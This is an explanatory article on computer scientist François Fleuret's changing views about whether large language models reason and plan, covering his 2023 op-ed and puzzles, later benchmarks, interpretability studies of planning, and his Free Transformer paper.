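# François Fleuret on the reasoning abilities and limits of large language models

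## January 2023: ChatGPT as a text predictor without a plan

François Fleuret is a computer scientist whose main research interest, according to *Biography* on his website, is machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs adjust themselves to fit examples. He focuses on computation and on how few examples a program needs to learn. As of September 2026, his home page lists him as a researcher at FAIR (Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory), a professor at the University of Geneva, and a co-founder of the company Neural Concept. His curriculum vitae dates the joint Meta and Geneva position to November 2024, so he was not yet at Meta when he first wrote about ChatGPT.

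A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on one. Researchers disagree about whether, and how far, a program built to predict text can reason. Fleuret has commented publicly on this question since January 2023.

Most of the early record consists of four texts. Fleuret's *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT* ("We need to talk about ChatGPT", 2023) gave readers of the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* a first account of the chatbot on 11 January. In April he released a free textbook, *The Little Book of Deep Learning* (2023), which he last updated in May 2026. *Strange Minds* (2023), a short essay with test questions, is dated 2 July, and the magazine *Nota* published a long interview with him, *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* ("The robot worth a billion monkeys"),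 in its July–August issue. Fleuret has also posted on X, but only some of those posts can still be retrieved. The record may therefore lack some of his opinions, and he may have changed his mind on some points earlier than the surviving texts show.

### Predicting the next word

In Nota, Fleuret begins his explanation with a program far too simple to be useful. It uses a table with one row and one column for each word in a 100,000-word dictionary, which makes 10 billion cells. Each cell gives how often the column's word comes directly after the row's word in a large collection of texts. Fleuret supposes that in the row for "Paris", the cell for "est" ("is") might hold 23%. To write, the program looks up the last word's row, picks the next word from it, and repeats with the new word.

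Such a table uses only the previous word, so once "is" has been written, "Paris" no longer affects what comes next. Making the table bigger is hopeless because it needs 10¹⁵ entries to cover two preceding words and 10⁵⁵ to cover ten. Nearly all the entries in the ten-word table would be empty, since nobody has ever written those ten words in that order.

GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, use a calculation instead. The program takes all the words that precede, combines them with a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and produces a probability for every word in the dictionary. Fleuret puts the number of parameters in ChatGPT at 175 billion, with an "it seems", which is less than twenty times the number of entries in the one-word table. The program then draws at random among the more probable words, adds the result to the text and starts again. Because of the draw, the same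 question can get a different answer each time. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a word or a piece of one.)

It is tempting to think that a program which writes one word at a time can only produce the kind of text that someone would write without thinking ahead. The mathematics gives no support to this. Fleuret, in *The Little Book of Deep Learning*, starts from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into next-word probabilities:

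P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ is the first word, x_T is the last, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation holds for any collection of texts, including one whose writers outlined every paragraph in advance. If a program had exactly the right next-word probabilities and drew one word after another from them, it would produce whole texts in the same proportions as the collection.

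Training is a search for parameters that bring the program's probabilities close to the right ones. It starts from random values and changes them little by little. What guides the changes is the training loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the word that came next. For each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, and the total for a text is the sum over its words. Suppose the training text is "Paris is large", and that training raises the probability of "large" after "Paris is" from 2% to 10%:

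| Word | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| is | 0.23 | 1.47 | 0.23 | 1.47 |
| large | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Whole text | 0.0000046 | 12.29 | 0.000023 | 10.68 |

The probabilities multiply and the losses add up, so lowering the loss is the same as making the real text more probable. Researchers often convert the average loss per word into perplexity, which Fleuret explains as the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. In the example, perplexity falls from about 60 to about 35.

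ChatGPT went through a further stage of training, because a pure text predictor asked "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "And what is the capital of Germany?". According to Fleuret in Nota, OpenAI had people rank sets of answers by preference, trained a second program on the rankings, and used that program's feedback to adjust ChatGPT toward answers people like.

### Interpolation and generalization

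A low loss on the training texts does not guarantee good answers to new questions. A model with too little data for its flexibility will often pick up peculiarities of the training examples and miss their underlying structure. Fleuret discusses this failure, known as overfitting. Correct answers to new questions are harder cases for arguments about reasoning, because a model can produce them in two ways. It can interpolate, which means blending or lightly adapting training examples, or it can generalize, which here means applying a rule that covers both the training examples and cases unlike them.

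In the Nota interview, Fleuret compares machine learning to billions of monkeys typing programs at random until one happens to calculate square roots. The tester enters 9, 81 and 100, hoping for 3, 9 and 10, and keeps whichever program passes.

Two programs could pass the test in different ways. The first stores the tested pairs and draws a straight line between neighbours, while the second calculates roots. For the root of 90, the first goes nine nineteenths of the way from 9 to 10 and gives 9.47, while the second gives 9.49. Both round to 9.5, which is correct to one decimal place, so the rounded answer doesn't show which method was used. The root of 10,000 distinguishes them, because the second program gives 100 while the first gives about 531 if it extends its last line.

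Fleuret told Nota that success on thousands of numbers gives statistical assurance that the program can find any other square root. As stated, this is too strong, because the assurance covers only numbers like those tested. Both programs would pass thousands of tests on numbers between 81 and 100 with a tolerance of 0.02.

In the square root example, 10,000 is clearly far outside the tested range. It's much harder to tell whether a question is new to a language model, since the training texts run to billions of pages and nobody knows everything in them. Some completions need no rule, and Fleuret would expect a model to memorize "the capital of Japan is...", for example. But a correct answer to a question that merely looks new may still be a light adaptation of something in those pages. The size of the model doesn't settle whether it has memorized an answer or learned a rule either. The classical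 advice was to keep a model from being too flexible, but Fleuret notes that very large models with extreme capacity still predict well on new data.

### The account in *Le Temps*

Much of Fleuret's op-ed is about scale. His example, OpenAI's GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 167 times as much text as the English Wikipedia contains. Fleuret explains the success of such systems by what Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, called the "bitter lesson": huge, crude methods that can absorb more data beat cleverer ones designed by hand.

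In *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT*, Fleuret writes that the models seem to think, and sometimes even seem to have an inner discourse, but that essentially they can do only one thing, which is to predict the word that continues an interrupted text. Doing this well takes knowledge, which he says the models have extracted from their training texts. Continuing "The capital of Switzerland is..." requires geography, "An immersed body undergoes a force..." requires physics, and "As she had got a bad mark, Sophie was..." requires some psychology.

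In a passage he later returned to, Fleuret says that a system like ChatGPT produces text one word at a time, with no preset aim or plan, so that each word is statistically coherent with the words before it. In his account, its only mental state is the text it has written so far, and it has no hidden thoughts. He considers the true things it often writes a side effect of statistical imitation.

The training task supports some of these claims more than others. Training optimizes the probability of the next word, but the task doesn't determine how the trained program computes that probability. The loss in the table above would be the same for a program that looked up "large" in a list and for one that used an internal map of cities.

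The claim about truth concerns what training optimizes, and it holds up well. If 70% of the training texts containing a sentence end it with the true word and 30% with a popular mistake, and nothing earlier in the text separates the two groups, a model that predicts the words at those rates has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. A model that gives the true word 99% and the mistake 1% has a loss of 1.39. Prediction training thus favours the model that reproduces the mistake as often as people make it. In Nota, Fleuret compares such a model to a child whose whole schooling consisted of French lessons. The child may answer "two plus two" with "equals four", but only because someone said that sentence in class.

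Fleuret adds in the op-ed that OpenAI further optimized ChatGPT for answers that human evaluators judged satisfactory. "Statistical imitation" therefore describes GPT-3 better than it describes ChatGPT, which was also trained to get good ratings. Optimizing for ratings doesn't ensure truth either, because a rater who doesn't know the subject can prefer a well-written wrong answer. Fleuret told Nota that the polish of ChatGPT's style persuades people of the content.

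The claim that the text is the only mental state is correct in one sense, because the program keeps nothing from earlier steps that the text does not determine. At each step it receives only the text so far, and its parameters do not change after training. Anyone with a copy of the program and the text could therefore repeat the calculations it made while choosing the previous words.

But the program could still have something inside it that deserves to be called a thought. A chess player can look at a board and work out a threat that isn't marked on it, because the position contains all the information needed. Likewise, a language model calculates billions of intermediate values between reading the text and choosing a word, and some of these could represent things the text never mentions. In January Fleuret denied that these values correspond to a mental state that evolves over time, but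 in July he called it an open question.

The claim that ChatGPT has no plan has the same weakness. The training task supports a modest version of it, because nobody built a planner into ChatGPT. In Nota, Fleuret contrasts GPT models with AlphaGo, the program for the board game Go, whose designers explicitly made it explore possible futures and pick the best. Training could still produce something that does a similar job, if doing so lowers the loss. For example, when an essay has reached the words "There are", having roughly worked out the reasons to come would help a model assign good probabilities to "three reasons" and "two reasons". Whether a given model does this has to be settled by experiments on its internals, because the fact that it writes one word at a time isn't evidence either way.

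Fleuret's remarks elsewhere in the same article support this objection. He writes that trained programs work in a mostly incomprehensible way, which he considers the most surprising of their remarkable features. If so, nobody could have observed in January 2023 that ChatGPT had no plan. They could only infer it from how OpenAI had trained the model, and that inference is weak. Fleuret withdrew the claim within months, in the Nota interview.

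In *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT*, Fleuret bases his account of ChatGPT's performance mainly on what people around him reported. Teachers at all levels had tried the chatbot on their assignments, and most confirmed that its answers would earn good or very good marks. These results are evidence of ability, but they don't show whether ChatGPT was interpolating or generalizing, since the web is full of school assignments and their solutions. Distinguishing the two requires questions whose answers nobody has written down.

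## Mid-2023: the puzzles GPT models solved and failed

By July 2023, Fleuret was making up such questions himself. *Strange Minds* contains four, which he put to GPT-4, released by OpenAI that March. The Nota interview contains a fifth, for ChatGPT. The models answered three correctly and got two wrong.

### Three correct answers

Fleuret told GPT-4 that Denise is taller than Louis and that Sophie is taller than Denise, and asked what follows about Sophie and Louis. GPT-4 correctly answered that Sophie is taller than Louis, since "taller than" is a transitive relation.

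In another question, a fragile glass stands outside on a table with legs of crystallized sugar, and GPT-4 had to say what would happen when it started to rain. It answered, also correctly, that the rain would dissolve the legs and the glass would fall and might break. This answer depends on several everyday facts: water dissolves sugar, a table without legs drops, and so does whatever stands on it.

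Fleuret gave ChatGPT a puzzle about invented animals. In it, bruixes hunt and eat blozufs. Flurbs are bigger than bruixes and can easily kill them when angry, but don't particularly hunt them. Fleuret asked why blozufs often stay near herds of flurbs. ChatGPT replied that it had no data on these fictional animals, but that the blozufs might be using the flurbs as protection from predators such as bruixes. This doesn't strictly follow from the question, since the blozufs might simply like the same grass, but it is the explanation that uses everything in the question. Fleuret told Nota that he invents words so that ChatGPT can't find ready-made answers, and that examples like this make it difficult to say the program has no capacity for reasoning.

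### Memorized answers and general rules

Fleuret writes that the answers about the heights and the sugar table "obviously cannot have been memorized". He thinks the model identified general rules during training because this was more efficient than memorizing individual cases. GPT-4's training data probably included many texts that chain comparisons, and the fact that sugar dissolves helps predict the endings of many different sentences.

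With 1,000 first names, there are about 997 million ways to fill the three places in the heights question, and that is for "taller" alone. A model that stored every case separately would need room for all of them and would still have no basis for answering combinations missing from its training texts, while a single rule covers them all. The efficiency argument is convincing as a case against word-for-word storage.

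It doesn't show how general the rule is, though. A template with blanks ("X is taller than Y, Z is taller than X, so Z is taller than Y") would also cover all 997 million cases, and it would fail if someone added a fourth person or reordered the sentences. School exercises in exactly this form are common. Such a template is between interpolation and generalization, because it works for new cases, but only those that resemble the old ones.

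The invented words have the same weakness. ChatGPT can't have read about blozufs, but nature writing has plenty of small animals that shelter beside large ones, and the question supplies the predator, the prey and the large neighbour. The sugar table is harder to explain this way because hardly anybody writes about furniture made of sugar, although "fragile", "sugar" and "rain" all suggest the same ending.

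Fleuret published no control variations of these puzzles, though they would have been easy to write. For example, if Denise admires Louis and Sophie admires Denise, nothing follows about Sophie and Louis, but a model that fills in a template might well conclude that Sophie admires Louis. Giving the table steel legs would be a similar control.

He also published only one answer to each question, even though the models choose their words partly at random. At the usual 95% confidence level, one correct answer is compatible with any success rate above 5%. A model that solved each of the three puzzles only half the time would still get all three right one time in eight, while even a model that is right nine times out of ten will occasionally produce a failure that someone could publish. Asking again helps to separate steady errors from noise, in people as well as models. *Reasoning as Pattern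 Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning in humans and language models, retested participants on questions they had missed and found only moderate consistency between their two responses.

Still, a single success can be enough to refute a claim of impossibility. The sugar table is enough to support Fleuret's conclusion in *Strange Minds* that the models "are not just parrots", but showing that a model applies a rule reliably takes much more evidence.

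### Two wrong answers

One of the failures was about fruit. Fleuret asked GPT-4 to describe ways to arrange three apples and two oranges so that no two identical fruits are next to each other. In a row, there are ten arrangements to consider:

AAAOO, AAOAO, AAOOA, AOAAO, AOAOA, AOOAA, OAAAO, OAAOA, OAOAA, OOAAA

Three apples in a row have two gaps between them, and each gap needs an orange to keep the apples apart. That uses both oranges, so AOAOA is the only solution. GPT-4 gave AOAOA and then added OAOAA, which ends in two adjacent apples.

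In the other failed puzzle, Fleuret draws a circle, a second circle inside it, and a point inside the second circle. He then draws a line through the point and asks for the minimum number of times the line intersects the circles. GPT-4 answered two.

The correct answer is four. Take one circle of radius r, and let d be the distance from its centre to the point, so that d is less than r. If t is the distance travelled along the line from the point, with negative values for the opposite direction, the line meets the circle where

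t² + 2bt + (d² − r²) = 0

Here b depends on the direction of the line. The two solutions multiply to d² − r², which is negative, so one solution is positive and the other is negative. The line therefore crosses the circle once on each side of the point. The point lies inside both circles, so every such line has four intersections, and the word "minimum" is a distraction. (If the circles were allowed to touch, a line through the place where they touch would have three, so two would still be wrong.)

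Two is the right answer for a single circle, so GPT-4 may have given the familiar answer to that easier question. That would be the kind of light adaptation that the heights question couldn't detect, but one response isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

Fleuret attributes the failures to the model's "profound deficits in spatial representation". He says it has these deficits because it has never had a physical existence and the literature omits the most obvious aspects of the world. Psychology research cited in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* gives this some support, linking the emergence of spatial cognition to having a body.

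But the explanation doesn't fit these two puzzles very well. The fruit puzzle is hardly spatial once it is written in letters. Someone who had never seen an orange could find the mistake in OAOAA by looking for two identical letters in a row. The circle puzzle involves lines that cut circles, which geometry textbooks discuss at length. And GPT-4 correctly answered the question about the glass, which seems to depend most on physical experience.

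The wording may have contributed to GPT-4's mistakes. "Describe ways" suggests that there are several, and GPT-4 gave two, while "minimum number" suggests that the number varies. All four prompts in *Strange Minds* also end by asking for a very concise answer, which discouraged GPT-4 from working anything out in writing. Fleuret himself says in Nota that this can make a large difference.

Fleuret calls what the models do "proto-reasoning" and finds its nature as hard to conceptualize as that of an insect or a goldfish. He does not conclude that they have reached a ceiling. Such a model can imitate highly complex classical programs, he says, so there is no clear formal limit that we know of on what it can do. He also warns against judging it as one would judge a person. We expect that someone who understood the sugar table would be unlikely to put two apples together, but we base that expectation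 on our knowledge of people.

### Changing the prompt

Fleuret gave Nota an example of an arithmetic problem that ChatGPT used to get wrong: I have 5 apples, I give 2 to my sister, I eat one, and my sister gives one back. (The answer is 5 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 3.) When the user added "proceed step by step", ChatGPT wrote out intermediate steps before its final answer, which is called chain of thought, and no longer made the mistake. The user can also supply a solved example, with remarks such as "so I have 3 left" after each event. ChatGPT then writes out the steps of a similar problem in the same way and, according to Fleuret, makes far fewer mistakes.

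He attributes this to the prompt creating a context that influences which words ChatGPT chooses. Writing out steps could also help because, when ChatGPT has to answer immediately, it must do all the arithmetic in the calculation that produces one word. If it first writes "3 left", that number becomes part of the text it receives at the next step, so the text serves as scratch paper.

Fleuret also gives an example from programming. ChatGPT may well make mistakes in a short program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, but Fleuret says it makes far fewer if the user adds "write as if you were a very good programmer". The training texts include code by people of varying skill, and the phrase steers the model toward code that came with praise. This makes any failed test harder to interpret, because a model that could have written a good answer may write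 a poor one if that is what usually follows such a prompt.

Fleuret also says in the interview that people rated ChatGPT's answers almost entirely in English, yet training on those ratings improved its answers in French and Chinese too. He calls this an emergent property, meaning an ability that a model gains without being trained for it directly. This is better evidence of generalization than the puzzles, because we know roughly what the ratings covered. However, the improvement was in answering the way people like, which needn't involve reasoning.

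*Nota* raises the possibility that ChatGPT's logical reasoning is only a side effect of its mastery of language. Fleuret leans toward calling this reasoning an emergent property. He gives no error counts for these examples.

### Longer puzzles and repeated questions

Later researchers did count errors, often with puzzles whose length they could adjust. In the best-known case, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) describe the study's design and dispute its conclusion in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*.

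The Apple team used four puzzles, took 25 samples for each version and checked every move with a simulator. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy versions. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on hard ones. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

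Anthropic's model Claude solved the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc one, which a beginner's program can do easily. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treats this as a humiliation. Khan and colleagues, who work at the drug company Pfizer, blame the test. Thirteen discs need 8,191 moves, and at their estimate of 8 tokens per move that takes about 65,500 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Even without this limit, a model that gets each move right with probability 0.9999 would complete all 8,191 moves without a mistake only 44% of the time.

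These objections hold for 13 discs, but they don't explain a failure at eight. Eight discs take 255 moves, or about 2,000 tokens. If Claude solved 80% of the seven-disc puzzles and made errors at a constant rate per move, it should have solved about 64% of the eight-disc ones. Either its error rate rose as the puzzle got longer, or it stopped trying to write out the full solution.

Khan and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o4-mini on a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. Without tools, it sometimes declared solvable versions logically impossible. When it could write and run code, it tested its plan on a version with 20 pairs, found that the plan failed, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, with the same tools, carried out a faulty plan and did not catch the error. This case study gives no success rates, but it suggests that some of the collapse came from having to carry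 out a long procedure without tools.

Later achievements also make the collapse look less like a general limit. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple critique with reasoning models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in one attempt in May 2026.

The heights question requires a model to chain comparisons. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, studied whether models can handle longer chains of reasoning than any they saw in training. They used over 23 million statements of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", training open models on statements with shorter proofs and testing them on statements with longer ones. Some models learned to write out a proof before judging a statement true or false, while others learned to judge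 it directly.

Writing out the proof generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. It hurt on narrow families of statements, by as much as 50 percentage points on the family with the longest proofs, so "proceed step by step" can make results worse. Many errors came from proofs the model never finished. Tong and colleagues compared this task with a simpler one, transitive inference, which is essentially Fleuret's heights question with longer chains. Their theory of transitive inference also predicts limits on deep problems. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so we can't infer from the results how far the best commercial models can go.

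*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a systematic version of Fleuret's puzzles. The Google team started with elementary mistakes by language models that people had shared on social media. They then wrote new questions that people find easy and that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

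The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family of questions counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on every try, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Yet with four tries, all five could solve every family. Their failures were inconsistent, so a test with one prompt could have shown either success or failure. Because the team chose questions that a model had already gotten wrong, the scores will be lower than on easy questions in general.

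### Spatial questions since 2023

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text. Fleuret described a slightly different deficit, because his puzzles had no pictures, whereas a model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may have misread the image. *StateSight* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles shown as images, distinguishes misreading the input image, which was the most common error, from taking a wrong approach to the reasoning, which was the second most common.

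Results on images vary widely with the task. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes counting regions and connected shapes, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Models did better than people on *FlowBench* (2026), which has questions about distances and positions in real scenes. GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time on relations such as which object is closer, while people were right 87.2% of the time. On questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the *FlowBench* questions, so the comparison is rough.

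*FlowBench* is evidence against one part of Fleuret's explanation, that the models lacked a body. GPT-6 Astra has no body either, so a body can't be necessary for this kind of spatial judgment. The other part, that texts leave out what is obvious, may still be right, because images can supply some of what writers omit.

There is less evidence on how current models handle spatial puzzles posed purely in text. *FloorplanQA* (2025) gave 15 language models symbolic descriptions of floor plans and found consistent failures, even though seven of the models were reasoning models. However, all 15 predate GPT-6. Visual Geometry Bench's *What do we measure?* sets out a harder test, in which a model must work out the overall shape of a figure from a description of its fragments. Given the scores on Humanity's First Exam, the best models should now rarely fail puzzles as short as Fleuret's. It is much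 less clear whether they would do as well on long, detailed layouts.

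## From "no plan" to hidden decisions: June 2023 to 2025

In Nota, Fleuret himself raises his January op-ed, where he wrote that ChatGPT has no plan when it answers, and says he has reconsidered. According to Fleuret, a few of his own experiments showed that a program of this type anticipates later words when it calculates the next one. It can write word by word and still have an idea of what it will talk about. He counts this among the emergent properties and says that looking further ahead is the efficient way the program found to predict the next word.

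Fleuret doesn't describe the experiments, and no technical note on them has turned up. The most likely candidates are two programs in his public code list, which he last changed around the middle of 2023. One is a small GPT that he trained to find shortest paths, and the other, called "path", is an experiment to assess some ability. Finding a shortest path would test anticipation well, because the right first step depends on where the path must end. But nothing in the list links either program to the interview, so the design and results of the experiments remain unknown. The experiments probably didn't involve ChatGPT's own calculations, because OpenAI keeps its parameters private.

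Fleuret is more cautious in *Strange Minds*. He asks, without answering, whether a model already has a rough draft of what will follow when it writes the first word, whether its billions of computed values amount to a mental state that evolves over time, and whether it actively navigates a representation of its knowledge. Leaving these questions open is compatible with the interview, since a model could anticipate a few words without having a draft of the whole answer.

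### Choosing "a" or "an"

English has a simple case in which the next word depends on a later one. Suppose that "Someone who handles financial records is..." continues with "an accountant" in 70% of the training texts, "a bookkeeper" in 25% and "an auditor" in 5%. The next word is only an article, but its probability depends on the nouns:

P(an) = 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75

Once the program has written "an", the probability of "accountant" rises to 0.70 / 0.75, or about 93%. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 70% again.

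A program that ignored the nouns might give "an" only 15%, because "a" is much more common in English. Its average loss on the article would be 1.46, compared with 0.56 for a program that gives "an" 75%. Training only to predict the next word therefore rewards a program for taking later words into account.

This doesn't prove that the model represents "accountant" when it writes "an". It may just have learned that "an" often follows "financial records is". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also cause it to write earlier words that lead up to that word.

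Being able to read a later word off a model's internal values is not enough to show that the model planned it. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, its future output is easy to predict, but it needs no plan to produce it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction for stories, since the internal values may contain information about a future event only because it helps predict the current word.

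Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used auxiliary programs to split the models' internal values into features, each of which tends to activate for one recognizable concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that favoured "an".

The researchers then set the features to zero, which made the models worse at choosing "an". In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five drastically improved its choices, while boosting random features did not. The changes hardly affected the models' choices in sentences that needed "a", which they favour anyway.

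The results depended heavily on model size. The 14-billion-parameter model used "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always used "a". On a similar task, smaller models could correctly calculate that one dog was left but still write "there are 1 dog".

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming is a test of longer plans because a line has to make sense as well as end in the right sound. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The team had expected the model to improvise and settle on a rhyme at the end.

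When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that it ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme. They also suppressed both candidate words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also affected the middle of the line, since without "rabbit" the model changed the words leading up to the ending to suit "habit".

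Lindsey and colleagues repeated the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, using "rabbit" and "green", and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. After the opening line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Other lines led up to the injected word less well, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

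This is good evidence that Haiku can plan a line, but not that it always does. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined, though its tools may have missed some. Haiku came out in October 2024, so the experiment can't show what ChatGPT did in January 2023. But it does show that Fleuret's original inference was wrong, since Haiku can plan even though it also writes one word at a time.

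The results for open models are weaker. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, and the largest found a full rhyme about 60% of the time. When they injected a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the largest models switched to it in about 40% of cases. But the words before the rhyme didn't lead up to the new ending any better than the original words had. The models usually wrote most of the line with little planning and looked back for the rhyme sound only near the end. A few features did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

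Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more than ten model sizes across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, the researchers could read the upcoming rhyme from the model's internal values at the line break, and more easily in larger models. They then replaced those values to test whether the models used them, and found that only Gemma-3-27B did. The others kept using the rhyming word in the first line, so the information at the line break had almost no effect on what they wrote.

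*What's the plan?* (2026) gives more support to the view that open models plan, and describes circuits in them that parallel those in Haiku. It also cites evidence from chains of thought. When a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write an explanation that leads to it, so they must be using that answer before they state it. In that case, though, the prompt supplies the answer, and the model only has to work toward it.

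Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason smaller models plan so little. During training, a model always receives the real text, even after predicting it badly. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway. Reinforcement learning, in which a model must continue from its own words, may create more pressure to plan. Planning increased with model size, so the failures of these fairly small models are weak evidence about the best current ones.

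The evidence supports Fleuret's retraction, although his statement in Nota is too broad if it covers all models of this type. The evidence only partly answers the question about a rough draft, because planning a rhyme word one line ahead is far less than outlining an essay.

Lindsey and colleagues also have evidence on whether a model navigates its knowledge. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate fact, that Dallas is in Texas, which neither the prompt nor the answer states, although it also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

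### Why hidden decisions could help

In October 2025, about a year after joining Meta, Fleuret published *The Free Transformer*, a paper on a related limit. The Transformer is the network design on which GPT models are based. Fleuret (2025) writes that the only decisions a standard Transformer makes are its choices of words.

This is compatible with planning, although it sounds like the claim he had withdrawn. Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" depend only on the text so far, and the only random step is drawing each word. The missing element, for Fleuret, is a hidden random choice that settles something about the whole text before any word reveals it. Such a choice is a latent variable, a hidden quantity that determines what kind of text a model produces.

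Fleuret's example is a model that writes positive and negative film reviews. A person would normally know which kind they were writing before they began. A standard model samples its first words, infers from them which kind of review it is writing, and continues accordingly. He objects that this makes the task harder than necessary, though he has no doubt that a large enough model with enough data would do it perfectly.

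He illustrates this with a coin. Toss a fair coin once, call the result Z, and write a series of symbols that copy it (1 for heads, 0 for tails), with a probability ε of getting each symbol wrong. If the coin shows heads, every symbol is 1 with probability 1 − ε, whatever came before. A model that can't see the coin has to estimate it from the symbols. If there have been n₁ ones and n₀ zeros, the calculation is

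P(next is 1) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × r / (1 + r), where r = ((1 − ε) / ε)^(n₁ − n₀)

(This is a simplified form of the formula in Fleuret's talk *The Free Transformer*. The paper's version accidentally swaps ε and 1 − ε.) With ε = 0.1 and a coin that shows heads, the probabilities are:

| Symbols so far | P(next is 1), coin visible | P(next is 1), coin hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
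| 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The last row shows how a single wrong symbol can disrupt a model's predictions. After 1 and 0, a model without the coin makes the same prediction as it did at the start, while a model with the coin is unaffected. Fleuret adds that a standard model develops concepts such as "negative review" only because they are needed to fit the training texts. He thinks this may be a fundamental weakness on unfamiliar cases, but he doesn't test that directly.

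Simpler methods could also supply the missing decision. Developers could put a label such as "negative" before each training review, but they would have to know in advance which properties matter. A model with a chain of thought could first write down what kind of review it intends to write. Fleuret says in the talk that training for reasoning is an attempt to address the same problem, but that it needs an already trained model, which has to express its decisions in words.

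### How the Free Transformer learns them

The Free Transformer adds random values to a standard model. For each token, it draws one of 65,536 equally likely values, the equivalent of 16 coin tosses. It feeds this value, Z, into the middle layer, so the second half of the network can use it. Later tokens can also use the values drawn for earlier ones.

At first these values are meaningless noise. Fleuret gives them meaning by adding an encoder during training, which reads the whole training text, including the words the model has yet to predict. Given a negative review, the encoder might choose values of Z that the model can learn to associate with negative reviews. The model then uses those values to help predict the review. When it later writes a new text, it has no encoder, so it draws Z at random, and this draw in effect determines which kind of review it writes.

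The encoder could cheat by copying the entire text into Z. The model would then predict the training text perfectly and be useless when it had to write alone. The standard solution, a variational autoencoder, is to maximize

E[log P(s | Z)] − D(q(Z | s) ‖ P(Z))

Here s is the training text, q is the encoder's distribution over values of Z, P(Z) is the blind draw, and E is the average over values that the encoder draws. The first term rewards good predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the encoder reveals about the text. Fleuret labels it "How much we cheat" in the talk. The divergence is zero if the encoder also draws blindly, and 16 bits per token if it always picks one definite value.

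In practice, Fleuret lets the encoder reveal a certain amount for free, because otherwise the model might learn to ignore Z. For a text of T tokens, training minimizes

loss = average next-word loss given Z + (1/T) × Σₜ max(0, Dₜ − κ)

where Dₜ is the amount revealed at token t and κ is the free allowance. An allowance of half a bit per token adds up to 250 bits over a 500-token review. Saying whether the review is positive takes one.

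Fleuret tested whether the model used Z on artificial lines of 64 characters. Each contained a block of eight identical letters at a random position, with exclamation marks scattered over the line as noise. He generated several lines with the same Z to see what they had in common.

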